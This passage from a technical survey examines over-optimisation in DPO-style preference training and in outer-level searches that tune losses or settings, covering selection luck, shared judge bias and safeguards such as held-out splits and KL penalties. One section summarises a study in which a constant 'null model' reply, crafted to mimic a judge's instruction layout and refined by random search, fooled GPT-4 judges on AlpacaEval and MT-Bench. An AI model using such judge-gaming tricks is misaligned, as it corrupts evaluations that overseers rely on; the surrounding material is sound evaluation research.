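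The main theorem on χPO guarantees that, with enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the reference model's answers cover well. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a limit on how much implied rewards can differ, including those of unseen answers. That limit matters because χPO's loss, like DPO's, is computed only from answers in the pairs. In the three-answer example, the drifted model's implied rewards for C and A differ by 3.9 under DPO's formula and 19.5 under χPO's. A limit of 10 would therefore exclude the drifted model only under χPO.

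Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o judging its summaries:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO and DPO performed equally well at the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one pass over the data. χPO's best result was barely better than DPO's, but its performance fell much less when β was too small or training ran too long. That would make β a safer outer variable, since a bad choice would do less damage. χPO's performance still declined after four passes at the larger β. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to private and noisy labels.

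### Importance weights and imitation terms

Nguyen and colleagues kept DPO's implied reward and changed the weight of each pair. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies a pair's loss by $u_w u_l$, the product of the two answers' probability ratios, up to a cap. If both answers become $e^2$ times less likely than under the reference model, the weight falls to $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, so a pair loses influence as the model moves away from both answers. In their summarisation runs with a low β, this worked like early stopping but needed no validation data.

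They compared several remedies on dialogue and general instructions, with one pass through the data and β at 0.05. The first two columns give win rates against the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model as judge | Dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.8 | 5.29 |
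| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.7 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO scored highest in three columns, and χPO scored highest in the fourth by about half a point. χPO scored below plain DPO on dialogue and MT-Bench, so its protection against over-optimisation may lower performance at an ordinary β. The length penalty beat DPO by two points when the reward model was the judge, but lost to it by 13 points when GPT-4 was the judge.

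The imitation term did little to prevent over-optimisation. In the summarisation runs with β at 0.01, DPO with this term still over-optimised, while χPO did not. Huang and colleagues proved that the term can fail even in their four-answer example, and that earlier guarantees for it rely on a condition that language models do not meet.

These remedies all still require choosing settings. IS-DPO's cap affects how far the model moves and how often it wins. For χPO, the β with the strongest guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy and on that policy's true reward. Huang and colleagues know of no clear way to find that β from the preference data.

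## How the outer level over-optimises its own score

An outer level's score can keep rising after the trained model has stopped improving, which adds a second kind of over-optimisation to the one already present in DPO. An outer level can also reduce DPO's original over-optimisation. Whether it reduces the problem or adds to it depends mostly on where the errors in its score come from.

### Labels, outer score and true quality

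Let $r$ be the reward implied by the preference labels, $s$ the outer score and $q$ the quality that people want. The inner level fits $r$, the outer level raises $s$, and nobody can measure $q$ exactly.

In ordinary supervised learning, $s$ and $q$ are close. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) describes the outer objective as a proxy for a model's error on new data. If the validation examples come from the same source as the new data, $s$ and $q$ differ only because the validation set is a limited sample. Keeping those examples out of training then helps considerably. According to the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it prevents the outer level from merely choosing settings that overfit the training loss.

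In preference learning, using separate examples isn't enough to remove bias. New pairs from the same annotators carry the same biases, and new prompts don't change the judge's preferences. So $s$ can differ from $q$ by chance, as when a lucky training run gets a high grade, or systematically, as when the judge prefers long answers.

### Choosing the best of 100 losses

Chance alone can mislead a search. Suppose 100 candidate losses have true qualities with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.058$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks 0.146 better than the average candidate.

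A formula that Gao and colleagues give for noisy reward models tells how much of this is real:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = \bar q + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\bar s)$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality, $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors, and the bars mark averages. The fraction is $0.0009/0.0034$, or about 0.26, so the winner is really about 0.039 better than average, and the other 0.107 of its measured lead is luck.

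| Losses tried | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.146 | 0.039 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.189 | 0.050 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.225 | 0.059 | 0.165 |

The real lead keeps growing, so errors of this kind make a search inefficient but not harmful. With perfect measurements, the best of 100 would lead by 0.075, about twice as much.

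However, researchers usually compare the winner with DPO, not with the average candidate. If DPO is truly 0.05 better than the average candidate and DPO's score is accurate, the winner will appear 0.096 better than DPO but actually be 0.011 worse. Researchers can then replace DPO with a slightly worse loss and report an improvement.

### DiscoPOP's search scores and later tests

The search that produced DiscoPOP allows a rough check of these numbers. GPT-4 wrote about 100 losses, and the resulting models were scored on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues published scores for four models trained with practically the same loss. Two used DPO, and a third used DPO with a tiny margin. The fourth used a loss from GPT-4 that weights pairs by their position in the batch, but with two pairs on each GPU the weights differed by only a tenth. The four scores run from 7.709 to 7.888, with a standard deviation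 of about 0.08. If that is the true measurement error, the best of 100 losses would score 0.21 above average but really be only 0.026 better.

A coding mistake can also make a search drop a reasonable idea. GPT-4 tried label smoothing, the idea behind conservative DPO, but its code simplifies to $0.45f(z)+0.55f(-z)$, where $f$ is DPO's logistic loss. This puts slightly more weight on the reversed label than on the real one, which trains the model towards the rejected answer. The loss scored 6.425, the lowest of the first 14 working losses in the published log. GPT-4 did not identify the mistake. It wrote that label smoothing "may not align well" with the task and moved on to other ideas.

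Only one of those 14 losses outscored DPO, and most scored much lower. The differences between good and bad losses are therefore larger than in the example with 100 losses, and the search probably did remove many bad ones. Luck matters most among the top losses, which are nearly equal. Lu and colleagues listed seven losses that beat DPO on MT-Bench, then tested them all on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on summarising Reddit posts. The last three columns are win rates in percent, and the summaries column compares each model's summaries with the ones people had preferred.

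| Loss | MT-Bench (search) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Corrected for length | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 84.7 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 81.9 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1 | 14.9 | 88.5 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 85.0 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 86.3 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 87.6 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 88.3 |
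| DPO (Hugging Face) | 7.810 | 12.0 | 14.7 | – |

Four of the seven, including the top two, had a lower AlpacaEval win rate than Lu and colleagues' DPO model. Six of the seven also did worse than DPO on summaries. The largest gain on MT-Bench was 0.09, which is close to the 0.08 difference between the two DPO models.

The averages show the effect of selection most clearly. On MT-Bench, which the search used as its score, the seven discovered losses average 7.935 and the two DPO models average 7.849. On AlpacaEval, which the search did not use, both groups average 11.6%.

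Among the seven losses, MT-Bench has a rank correlation of 0.32 with AlpacaEval and zero with summaries. These figures need some caution because seven losses are too few for a precise correlation, and all seven came from the top of the list, where MT-Bench scores span less than 0.08. Even a fairly good test would be unreliable at ordering candidates with such similar scores. MT-Bench may still be a useful guide to the whole set of 100.

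The seven losses seem to differ on AlpacaEval, where their win rates span six points with standard errors of about one, but their MT-Bench scores barely differed. A different outer score could also have led the search to a different loss. Lu and colleagues note that accuracy on held-out preference pairs did not closely track MT-Bench scores, and DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy of the four losses they plotted.

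The later tests also influenced the choice of DiscoPOP, so its results on them may be partly luck too. If seven losses were equally good and each win rate had a standard error of one point, luck alone would put the highest about 1.35 points above the average. DiscoPOP's lead over DPO was 2.0 points. Some of that lead probably comes from selection, but the exact correction is unclear because DiscoPOP was only third on AlpacaEval.

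### Errors that repeat in a retest

Measuring the winner again removes most of the luck from its score, but it doesn't remove any bias from the judge, because the same bias affects both measurements.

Take 100 losses that differ in how much padding they add to answers. Let the judge's bonus for padding be $b$, and let padding reduce true quality by half as much. Let $a$ stand for everything else that makes one loss better than another. Then

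$$q = a - 0.5\,b, \qquad s = q + b = a + 0.5\,b$$

With standard deviations of 0.03 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, and no random error, the scores again have a standard deviation of 0.058. The winner again looks 0.146 better than average but is actually 0.069 worse, and every retest with the same judge will give the same 0.146 lead.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed how far a judge's score can be from quality. They submitted a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Simple attempts at persuasion, such as "Pick me!", won less than 1% of comparisons. But a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, because it led the judge, GPT-4, to overlook the real answers and compare two empty ones.

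They then improved the reply with a random search, adding a prefix and keeping changes that made GPT-4 more likely to choose the reply. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. On MT-Bench, a similar search raised the first-turn score from 7.75 to 9.55.

The search for AlpacaEval used ten prompts from a public dataset and none of AlpacaEval's own 805, yet the reply it found worked on those too. Testing on held-out prompts gave no protection because the flaw was in the judge. The correction for length also raised the null model's win rate by about ten points, because its reply was short.

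An outer level for DPO is unlikely to find this trick. It can change the model only through training, and ordinary preference pairs contain nothing like the null model's reply. It can change length and style much more easily, because answers in the training data already vary in both. Zheng and colleagues note that length and style biases usually arise unintentionally but can still make benchmark rankings differ from people's preferences.

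### Loosening the limits on the inner level

If the outer variable includes β or another limit on how far the trained model can move, and the outer score doesn't penalise drift, the outer level may raise its score by removing the limit.

A small example shows when this happens. A prompt has three possible answers: terse, full and padded. The reference model writes them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0.2, but the labels overrate padding and imply rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. The table shows the fully trained DPO model's average quality at each β and the average scores it would get from two judges. One judge overrates padding exactly as the labels do, and the other has half that bias.

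| β | Padded answers | True quality | Score, half the bias | Score, same bias as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 24% | **0.67** | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 51% | 0.58 | **0.91** | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.24 | 0.86 | **1.48** |

An accurate judge would lead the outer level to a β of 0.5, the best of the four values. The judge with half the bias would lead it to 0.25, which makes the model somewhat worse. The judge with the same bias as the labels would lead it to 0.1, where the model is worse than before training.

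Some existing outer levels have this kind of freedom. ε-DPO adjusts β for each pair with no lower limit. Yuan and colleagues evolved the drift penalty itself, using average task performance as the outer objective with no separate term for drift. Their tasks were mathematics and short programs, where automatic checks leave little room for the kind of bias in the example. The same search would be riskier with a chat judge as its outer score.

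A search can also remove a limit by accident. GPT-4's code for PFL, one of the seven losses in the DiscoPOP catalogue, left out β. This was roughly equivalent to setting β to 1, twenty times the intended value, so it probably kept the model closer to the reference. Nothing in the search ensured that the mistake would have this effect rather than let the model move further away. PFL did worst of the seven on both later tests.

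### A hundred trials and an outer gradient

How much pressure an outer level adds depends partly on how it searches. Suppose the score changes roughly linearly with $D$ outer variables, and a search draws candidates at random around a starting point. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, whatever $D$ is. A candidate moved the same typical distance from the start along the outer gradient scores $\sqrt{D}$ standard deviations above average.

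For seven outer variables, $\sqrt{D}$ is 2.6, so following the gradient that far selects about as strongly as 100 random trials. For 2,000 outer variables, it is 45, which no feasible number of random trials could match. Real scores stop being linear long before that, but the comparison explains why an outer gradient over thousands of weights can fit the quirks of a validation set and a random search cannot. GPT-4's search for losses probably falls between the two, since it could build on earlier scores.

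Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived limits on the expected gap between validation loss and loss on new data. For $T$ outer steps or trials and $m$ validation examples, the limits grow like

$$\text{best of } T \text{ trials: } \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{m}}, \qquad \text{outer gradient: } \frac{T^{\kappa}}{m}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Going from 100 to 10,000 trials raises the limit for selection by about 40%. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, the same increase in gradient steps raises the other limit tenfold. More validation data helps the gradient method more, since four times as many examples cut its limit to a quarter but only halve the limit for selection.

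The gradient method's limit can also grow exponentially with the number of inner steps the gradient passes through. A longer look-ahead, the usual remedy for short-horizon bias, may therefore let the outer level fit the validation set more closely.

Bao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, half of them with wrong labels. The outer level learned a weight for each image from 200 correctly labelled ones. With many outer steps and a long look-ahead, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. Random search over the weights never overfitted in this way, but its validation loss stayed clearly higher. In another task, with around 200,000 outer variables, even 10,000 random trials barely improved the validation loss.

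*On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) reports a similar test with 2,000 learned weights and 1,000 validation images, in which the test loss rose when the inner level ran for eight iterations. According to *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026), existing theories cannot soundly explain overfitting to the validation set. Bao and colleagues assume that validation and test examples come from the same distribution, and the experiments in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) rely on the same assumption. These results therefore cover chance errors but not a biased judge.

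When a search compares very few options, luck adds little to the best score. Qu and colleagues, for example, chose between three confidence thresholds for PACMR-DPO. Averaged over six settings, the win rate was 60.6% at the chosen threshold and 57.6% and 56.2% at the other two. If the three were equally good, choosing the highest average would inflate the win rate by only about 0.6 points.

But the number of trials is a poor measure of how much harm the outer level can do. In the example with padded answers, the outer level chose from only four values of β, and that choice raised the share of padded answers from 24% to 95%. Most of the pressure came from the inner training, and the choice of β controlled how much of it took effect.

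### The case for a second level

Ordinary DPO is protected from errors in its labels only by limits that somebody set in advance, and those may be wrong. With a β of 0.1, a common default, the model in the padding example would end up worse than before training. An outer level with an accurate judge would reduce this over-optimisation by raising β to 0.5, which would nearly triple the model's quality.

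The judge need not be perfect, either. If its errors are unrelated to what the labels reward, they average out over many answers and leave a signal in the right direction. Qu and colleagues prove the ideal case, in which an outer level with correct labels undoes the label noise for every pair. Bao and colleagues' experiment on digits is a practical case, in which half of the training labels were wrong. 200 correct labels were enough for the gradient method to reach a lower test loss than random search in most settings, although it tended to overfit later.

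An outer variable with few adjustable numbers has little room to fit chance errors. When $p$ numbers are fitted to $m$ examples, the gap between the loss on those examples and the loss on new ones is about $p/m$, by a standard statistical approximation. MetaPO's weighting rule has seven adjustable numbers, so with 1,000 validation pairs the gap would be about 0.007, compared with a DPO loss of 0.693 at the start of training. Bao and colleagues fitted 2,000 weights to 200 images. That ratio of 10 is far too large for the approximation to hold, and their outer level did overfit.

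This argument is strong against chance but doesn't extend to shared bias. Although β is a single number, selecting it with a judge that had the same bias as the labels still moved it from the best value in the table to the worst. A rule with seven parameters can't memorise individual validation pairs, but it can learn to give more weight to pairs with long chosen answers if length affects the features it receives.

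### The condition that separates help from harm

For a fully trained DPO model, one can calculate how the average outer score responds to a looser limit. The model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and differentiating the average of $s$ with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(r,s) = \mathrm{Cov}(r,q) + \mathrm{Cov}(r,\,s-q)$$

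The covariances are over the answers the model writes. The first term on the right is the real effect on quality, and the second is the part due to errors in the outer score.

If those errors are unrelated to the reward that the labels imply, the second term is zero and the outer level stops lowering β where quality peaks. If the errors favour the same answers as the labels do, the outer level lowers β past that point. In the extreme case where $s$ equals $r$, the derivative is the variance of $r$, which is never negative, so a lower β always scores better. At a β of 0.25 in the padding example, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$ is −0.087 and the variance of $r$ is +0.085, so lowering β further would reduce quality about as fast as it raised the biased score.

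Similarly, a pair gains weight when its gradient agrees with the outer gradient, so errors in the outer score cause harm when they match errors in the training labels. A second level therefore helps when its score has enough information about quality and its errors are unrelated to the label errors, but it harms when shared errors outweigh that information, especially if the outer variable can loosen a limit.

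| Method | Basis of the outer score | Errors shared with the training labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses evolved on the simulated ant | true reward | none | large gains with flipped labels |
| DORM | small validation set | few, if its labels are accurate | better reward model |
| MetaPO | 3% of the training pairs | annotators' common biases | higher win rates |
| DiscoPOP | GPT-4's grades | some of GPT-4's biases | about level with DPO |
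| PACMR-DPO | the model's choice after rewording | whatever the model has learned | gains with random flips |
| MetaAPO | the inner loss | nearly all | higher win rates, with a strong dependence on the reward model |
| Meta-Rewarding | the model's view of its own judgements | nearly all | better answers, but judge's scores drifted upwards |

The results partly fit the condition. The evidence of correcting bad labels is clearest for the outer levels with the most independent scores, and the meta-judge's preference for high scores reinforced itself. The ant experiment also shows that the condition has to hold for the model's eventual task. The true reward scored the robot exactly but contained no information about written answers, and the evolved losses with a learned $f$ performed poorly on language models.

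DiscoPOP's MT-Bench score was less independent of its training data than it looks, because GPT-4 both graded MT-Bench and labelled UltraFeedback, which supplied part of that data. The later tests of chat and summaries also used GPT-4 models as judges. They could reveal whether the MT-Bench score was due to chance, but a bias shared by the GPT-4 judges would have raised the results on every test.

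MetaAPO and Meta-Rewarding are harder to fit to a simple rule, because both improved win rates using scores that share nearly all their errors with the training labels. Both also trained on new answers from the current model, which can help by itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such answers can be noisy, yet MetaAPO's outer level has no independent way to detect this noise. GPT models judged the final answers for both methods, so a bias towards the same style could account for some of the gains. None of the seven studies tested the effect of shared errors directly by varying them while holding everything else fixed.

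Independent scores for open-ended chat are scarce, because strong language models both label most DPO datasets and judge the popular benchmarks. Carefully checked human labels are an alternative, but they are expensive, so the sets are small and errors due to chance return. With 256 pairs, for example, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, and a set that small may also be unrepresentative.

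## Testing an outer level and limiting its over-optimisation

Researchers usually put more effort into a new outer level than into the DPO model they compare it with. For DiscoPOP, Lu and colleagues trained models with about a hundred new losses but left DPO at the settings of a published recipe. Some of the gain in such a comparison may come from the number of attempts rather than the outer level.

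### What a fair test needs

A fair baseline for an outer level is DPO with its own settings, such as β and the learning rate, tuned over the same number of training runs. Both scores are then the best of equally many attempts, so luck inflates them by a similar amount and mostly cancels out in the comparison.

When an outer level learns within a single run, the runs to count are those used to choose its own settings. Li and colleagues tested different values for MetaPO's margin weight, decay rate and update interval, and each default scored highest on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark they also use for their main results. If they chose the defaults by these scores, the choice hardly affected the outcome, since neighbouring values scored only 0.1 to 0.6 points lower.

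An outer level should also be compared with simple hand-made rules. On Llama-3-8B, using perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) to drop a fifth of the pairs raised DPO's win rate from 47.5% to 48.9%, a third of MetaPO's gain.

Each method also needs to be run with several random seeds, and the seeds must change the training run. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026, not the Li of MetaPO) found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% on school mathematics with each of three seeds, because a default in PyTorch, a standard software library, shuffled the data identically every time. After this was fixed, three independent runs averaged 49.08%.

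Repeating training with different seeds measures only the variation between training runs. MetaPO's win rates vary by about 0.4 points across three runs, but AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points. Models that answer the same prompts share part of this error, so the difference between their win rates is more precise than either win rate alone. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO variant with a fixed margin won 52.2% of comparisons with DPO, with an interval from 45.8% to 58.7%. This interval is wide even though it covers only one trained model and does not account for the choice of settings.

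Finally, the test needs prompts and a judge that the outer level has not used. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same answers. For trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the two judges ranked nine DPO settings almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers hardly differed. Close agreement makes it unlikely that a ranking reflects a quirk of one judge, but the judges could still share a bias.

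### Equal tuning of DPO and its rivals

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight preference losses the same way, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately.

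On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the eighth won 87%. The pattern was clearer for Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, where the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3. An outer level that only changes the function $f$ applied to the margin can choose only among pairwise losses, whose scores varied less than those of all eight.

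Tuning had a larger effect than many changes to the loss function. ORPO and ASFT, a pointwise loss, originally had no β. Adding and tuning one raised their length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates by 3.5 and 8.3 points, respectively, on the same Llama model.

The next table compares these differences with the gains researchers have reported for outer levels. The comparison is rough because the models and baselines differ.

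| Comparison | Difference on Arena-Hard, in points |
|---|---|
| Best and worst pairwise loss, equally tuned | 2.5 |
| Average pairwise and average pointwise loss, equally tuned | 4.9 |
| MetaPO and FocalPO, Llama-3-8B | 1.6 |
| MetaPO and DPO, Llama-3-8B | 3.1 |
| ε-DPO and DPO, Llama-3-8B | 4.1 |
| MetaAPO and Online DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 |

MetaPO's lead over FocalPO is smaller than the gap between the best and worst pairwise losses. Its lead over DPO is slightly larger than that gap, and MetaAPO's lead over Online DPO is more than twice the gap. The methods did not have equal tuning budgets in any of these comparisons.

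Li compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs of each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But the test could easily have missed a real gain, because DPO's accuracy varied by 2.3 points between runs. A variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significantly better, and ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. Li also used each variant's default settings. Twelve of the 20 methods ended with the same training loss for every seed, which suggests that the seed fault affected these runs too.

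Two results from the same study are reasons to test at full size and on more than one task. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. The scores of five methods spanned 19 points on school mathematics, the task used for training, but only half a point on harder problems.

Mahadik and colleagues kept the DPO loss and varied only β and the learning rate. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting scored 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's total improvement over the model before preference training was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting level. They trained only one model per setting, so some of the range is due to chance.

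Settings borrowed from another project can be a poor baseline. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best of nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback, as measured by average score across eleven benchmarks.

The same experiments add to the evidence against held-out DPO loss as an outer score. At each of five model sizes, Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss. On chat benchmarks, that setting scored on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst. Different values of β put the loss on different scales, but this does not fully explain the result. Among learning rates at a fixed β, the rank correlation between low loss and good results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

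Researchers can drop weak settings early and still tune a baseline well. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking.

These studies did not add label noise, so they provide little evidence about the setting where outer levels have shown the largest gains. On dialogue with 30% of labels flipped, PACMR-DPO beat DPO by far more than a small difference between tuned losses could explain. A tuned DPO model would still be the right baseline, since a higher β or earlier stopping may also limit the damage from wrong labels.

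### The published methods side by side

In the table, a count of "one" training run excludes any runs used to choose the method's own settings. "Separate" means the final test used a different measure from the outer score, although the two may share biases.

| Method | Outer variable | Outer score | Training runs | Final test | Judge in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | code of the loss | GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench | about 100 | new prompts, same family of judges | models |
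| Evolved MPO losses | small networks inside the loss | true reward in a simulator | 65,536 robots | same reward for robots, separate for language models | simulator; a model |
| AutoPref | code of the loss and weights | cost of routes and schedules | two short runs per candidate | new problems, same measure | exact calculation |
| MetaPO | seven numbers in a weighting rule | loss and margins on validation pairs | one | separate | models |
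| PACMR-DPO | weighting network | the model's consistency after rewording | one | separate, apart from the choice of one threshold | a model |
| DORM | weight of each dataset | loss with and without validation data | two copies of a reward model | separate | benchmark labels; a model |
| MetaAPO | weight of stored and new pairs | the training loss | one | separate | a model |
| Bandit over reference models | reference model for each step | accuracy on validation pairs | one | new pairs, same measure | dataset labels |
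| ε-DPO | β for each pair | margins on the training pairs | one | separate | models |
| Meta-Rewarding | the judge | the model's ranking of its own judgements | one, in four rounds | separate | models |

No row includes human judgements of the trained language model's answers. MetaPO comes closest, but its human ratings tested the weights rather than the model's answers.

### Separate data for training, choosing and testing

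The basic safeguard is to split the data into three parts. The inner level trains on the first, the outer level scores the resulting models on the second, and the researchers use the third only once, to measure final performance. Because no choice depended on the third part, luck in the search cannot inflate the final result.

Wu and Echarghaoui split their data when they weighted reference models, using 5,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They used two datasets and repeated the experiment with three random samples of one and five of the other. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) applied the same principle to ordinary tuning, choosing DPO's settings and stopping points by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores.

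The split leaves fewer pairs for training, but a small outer level doesn't need many validation pairs. MetaPO's win rate was 50.3% with 500 validation pairs, 50.9% with 1,000 and 51.6% with 2,000, with no further gain at 10,000. The test part also needs enough pairs, since an accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

A three-way split does not remove a bias that all three parts share, and it stops protecting against chance if researchers look at the test result, change the method and test again.

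### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

A search that consults one validation set hundreds of times gradually fits its accidents. Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy in 2015, in *The Ladder*, for machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit again and again and watch a public leaderboard. Their algorithm restricts what each submission can reveal:

1. Choose a step size. Score the starting method, round the score to the nearest step and store it as the record.
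2. Score the next candidate on the validation set, but don't show the result to the search.
3. If the candidate beats the record by more than one step, its rounded score becomes the new record. Otherwise the record stays as it was.
4. Show the search only the record, then return to step 2.

Small differences, which are the most likely to be due to chance, therefore give the search no information. The record can also change only a limited number of times, so testing even thousands of candidates reveals little about the validation set.

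DiscoPOP's search shows both the benefit and the drawback of the Ladder. With a step of 0.1, slightly more than the spread between practically identical runs, the Ladder would record DPO's score of 7.888 as 7.9, and a new loss would need more than 8.0 to replace it. The best of the hundred scored 7.978, so GPT-4 would have received 7.9 every time and the search would have ended with DPO. That matches the later tests, where the discovered losses did no better than DPO on average. But GPT-4 would also have had no information about which losses were bad, and in Lu and colleagues' image experiment the search did worse without scores. A compromise is to give the search detailed scores from one set of prompts and use the Ladder on a second set to decide which loss to keep.

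For $k$ candidates and $n$ validation examples, with scores between 0 and 1, Blum and Hardt proved that the record's error is at most about

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to a constant factor. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.23 for 100 candidates and 0.25 for 10,000. The number of candidates hardly matters, but the guarantee is too loose to confirm a gain of two percentage points. It also treats each candidate as fixed, so it does not cover the luck of a training run.

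Dwork and colleagues published the reusable holdout in the same year. It compares a candidate's scores on training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score to the search. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget. For a language model, the two scores could be win rates on training prompts and held-out prompts.

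Both algorithms come from other work, and none of the methods in the table uses either. The algorithms need no extra training runs, but neither provides a gradient, so MetaPO, for example, could use them to choose between finished runs but not to adjust its seven numbers.

### Fresh human labels

New human labels at the outer level can correct a bias that language-model judges share. If each round also uses new prompts, the search can't overfit to one set of them. The closest test so far is on reward models, where Driss and colleagues chose the weights of preference pairs by how well the reward model reproduced human votes. For DPO itself, Qu and colleagues tried outer-level labels checked by three language models rather than people.

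Having people evaluate every candidate loss would take too many labels. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about $50/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ comparisons, so it takes about 2,500 comparisons for a win rate of 52% to be two standard errors above a tie. A hundred candidate losses would need 250,000 comparisons. It is more practical to use a model judge to shortlist a few candidates and have people compare those.

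Raters from the same pool as those who labelled the training pairs, with the same instructions, may also add little.

### A penalty on drift in the outer score

The outer score can include a penalty for moving away from the reference model, such as $s-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. RLHF has the same kind of penalty at the inner level, but none of the methods in the table has one in its outer score. Estimating the KL term adds little computation, since it needs only a sample of the trained model's answers and their log-probabilities under both models.

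In the earlier example with terse, full and padded answers, the judge with the same bias as the labels led the outer level to the lowest β, where the model was worst. With $\lambda=0.5$ its choice changes:

| β | KL divergence | Biased score | Score minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.98 | **0.72** |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | **1.48** | 0.12 |

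The outer level now picks a β of 0.5, which is also the best value for true quality, but only because $\lambda$ was set correctly. When the score has exactly the same bias as the labels, the policy that maximises the score minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the one that fully trained DPO reaches with β equal to $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the outer level would pick a β of 0.1 again. The penalty prevents unlimited drift, but someone still has to decide how much drift to allow by choosing $\lambda$, just as they would have by choosing β.

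### Smaller and shorter searches

A small outer variable has little capacity to fit chance errors, and for pair weights, keeping it small seems to reduce performance very little. When Li and colleagues replaced MetaPO's seven-number rule with larger networks and tuned their learning rates, the best network won 51.8% of comparisons, against 51.6% for the simple rule.

Stopping the outer level early is common in supervised learning, but Bao and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits showed that the outer score can't be used to decide when to stop. That decision requires data that the outer level does not use, and the final test requires another separate set.

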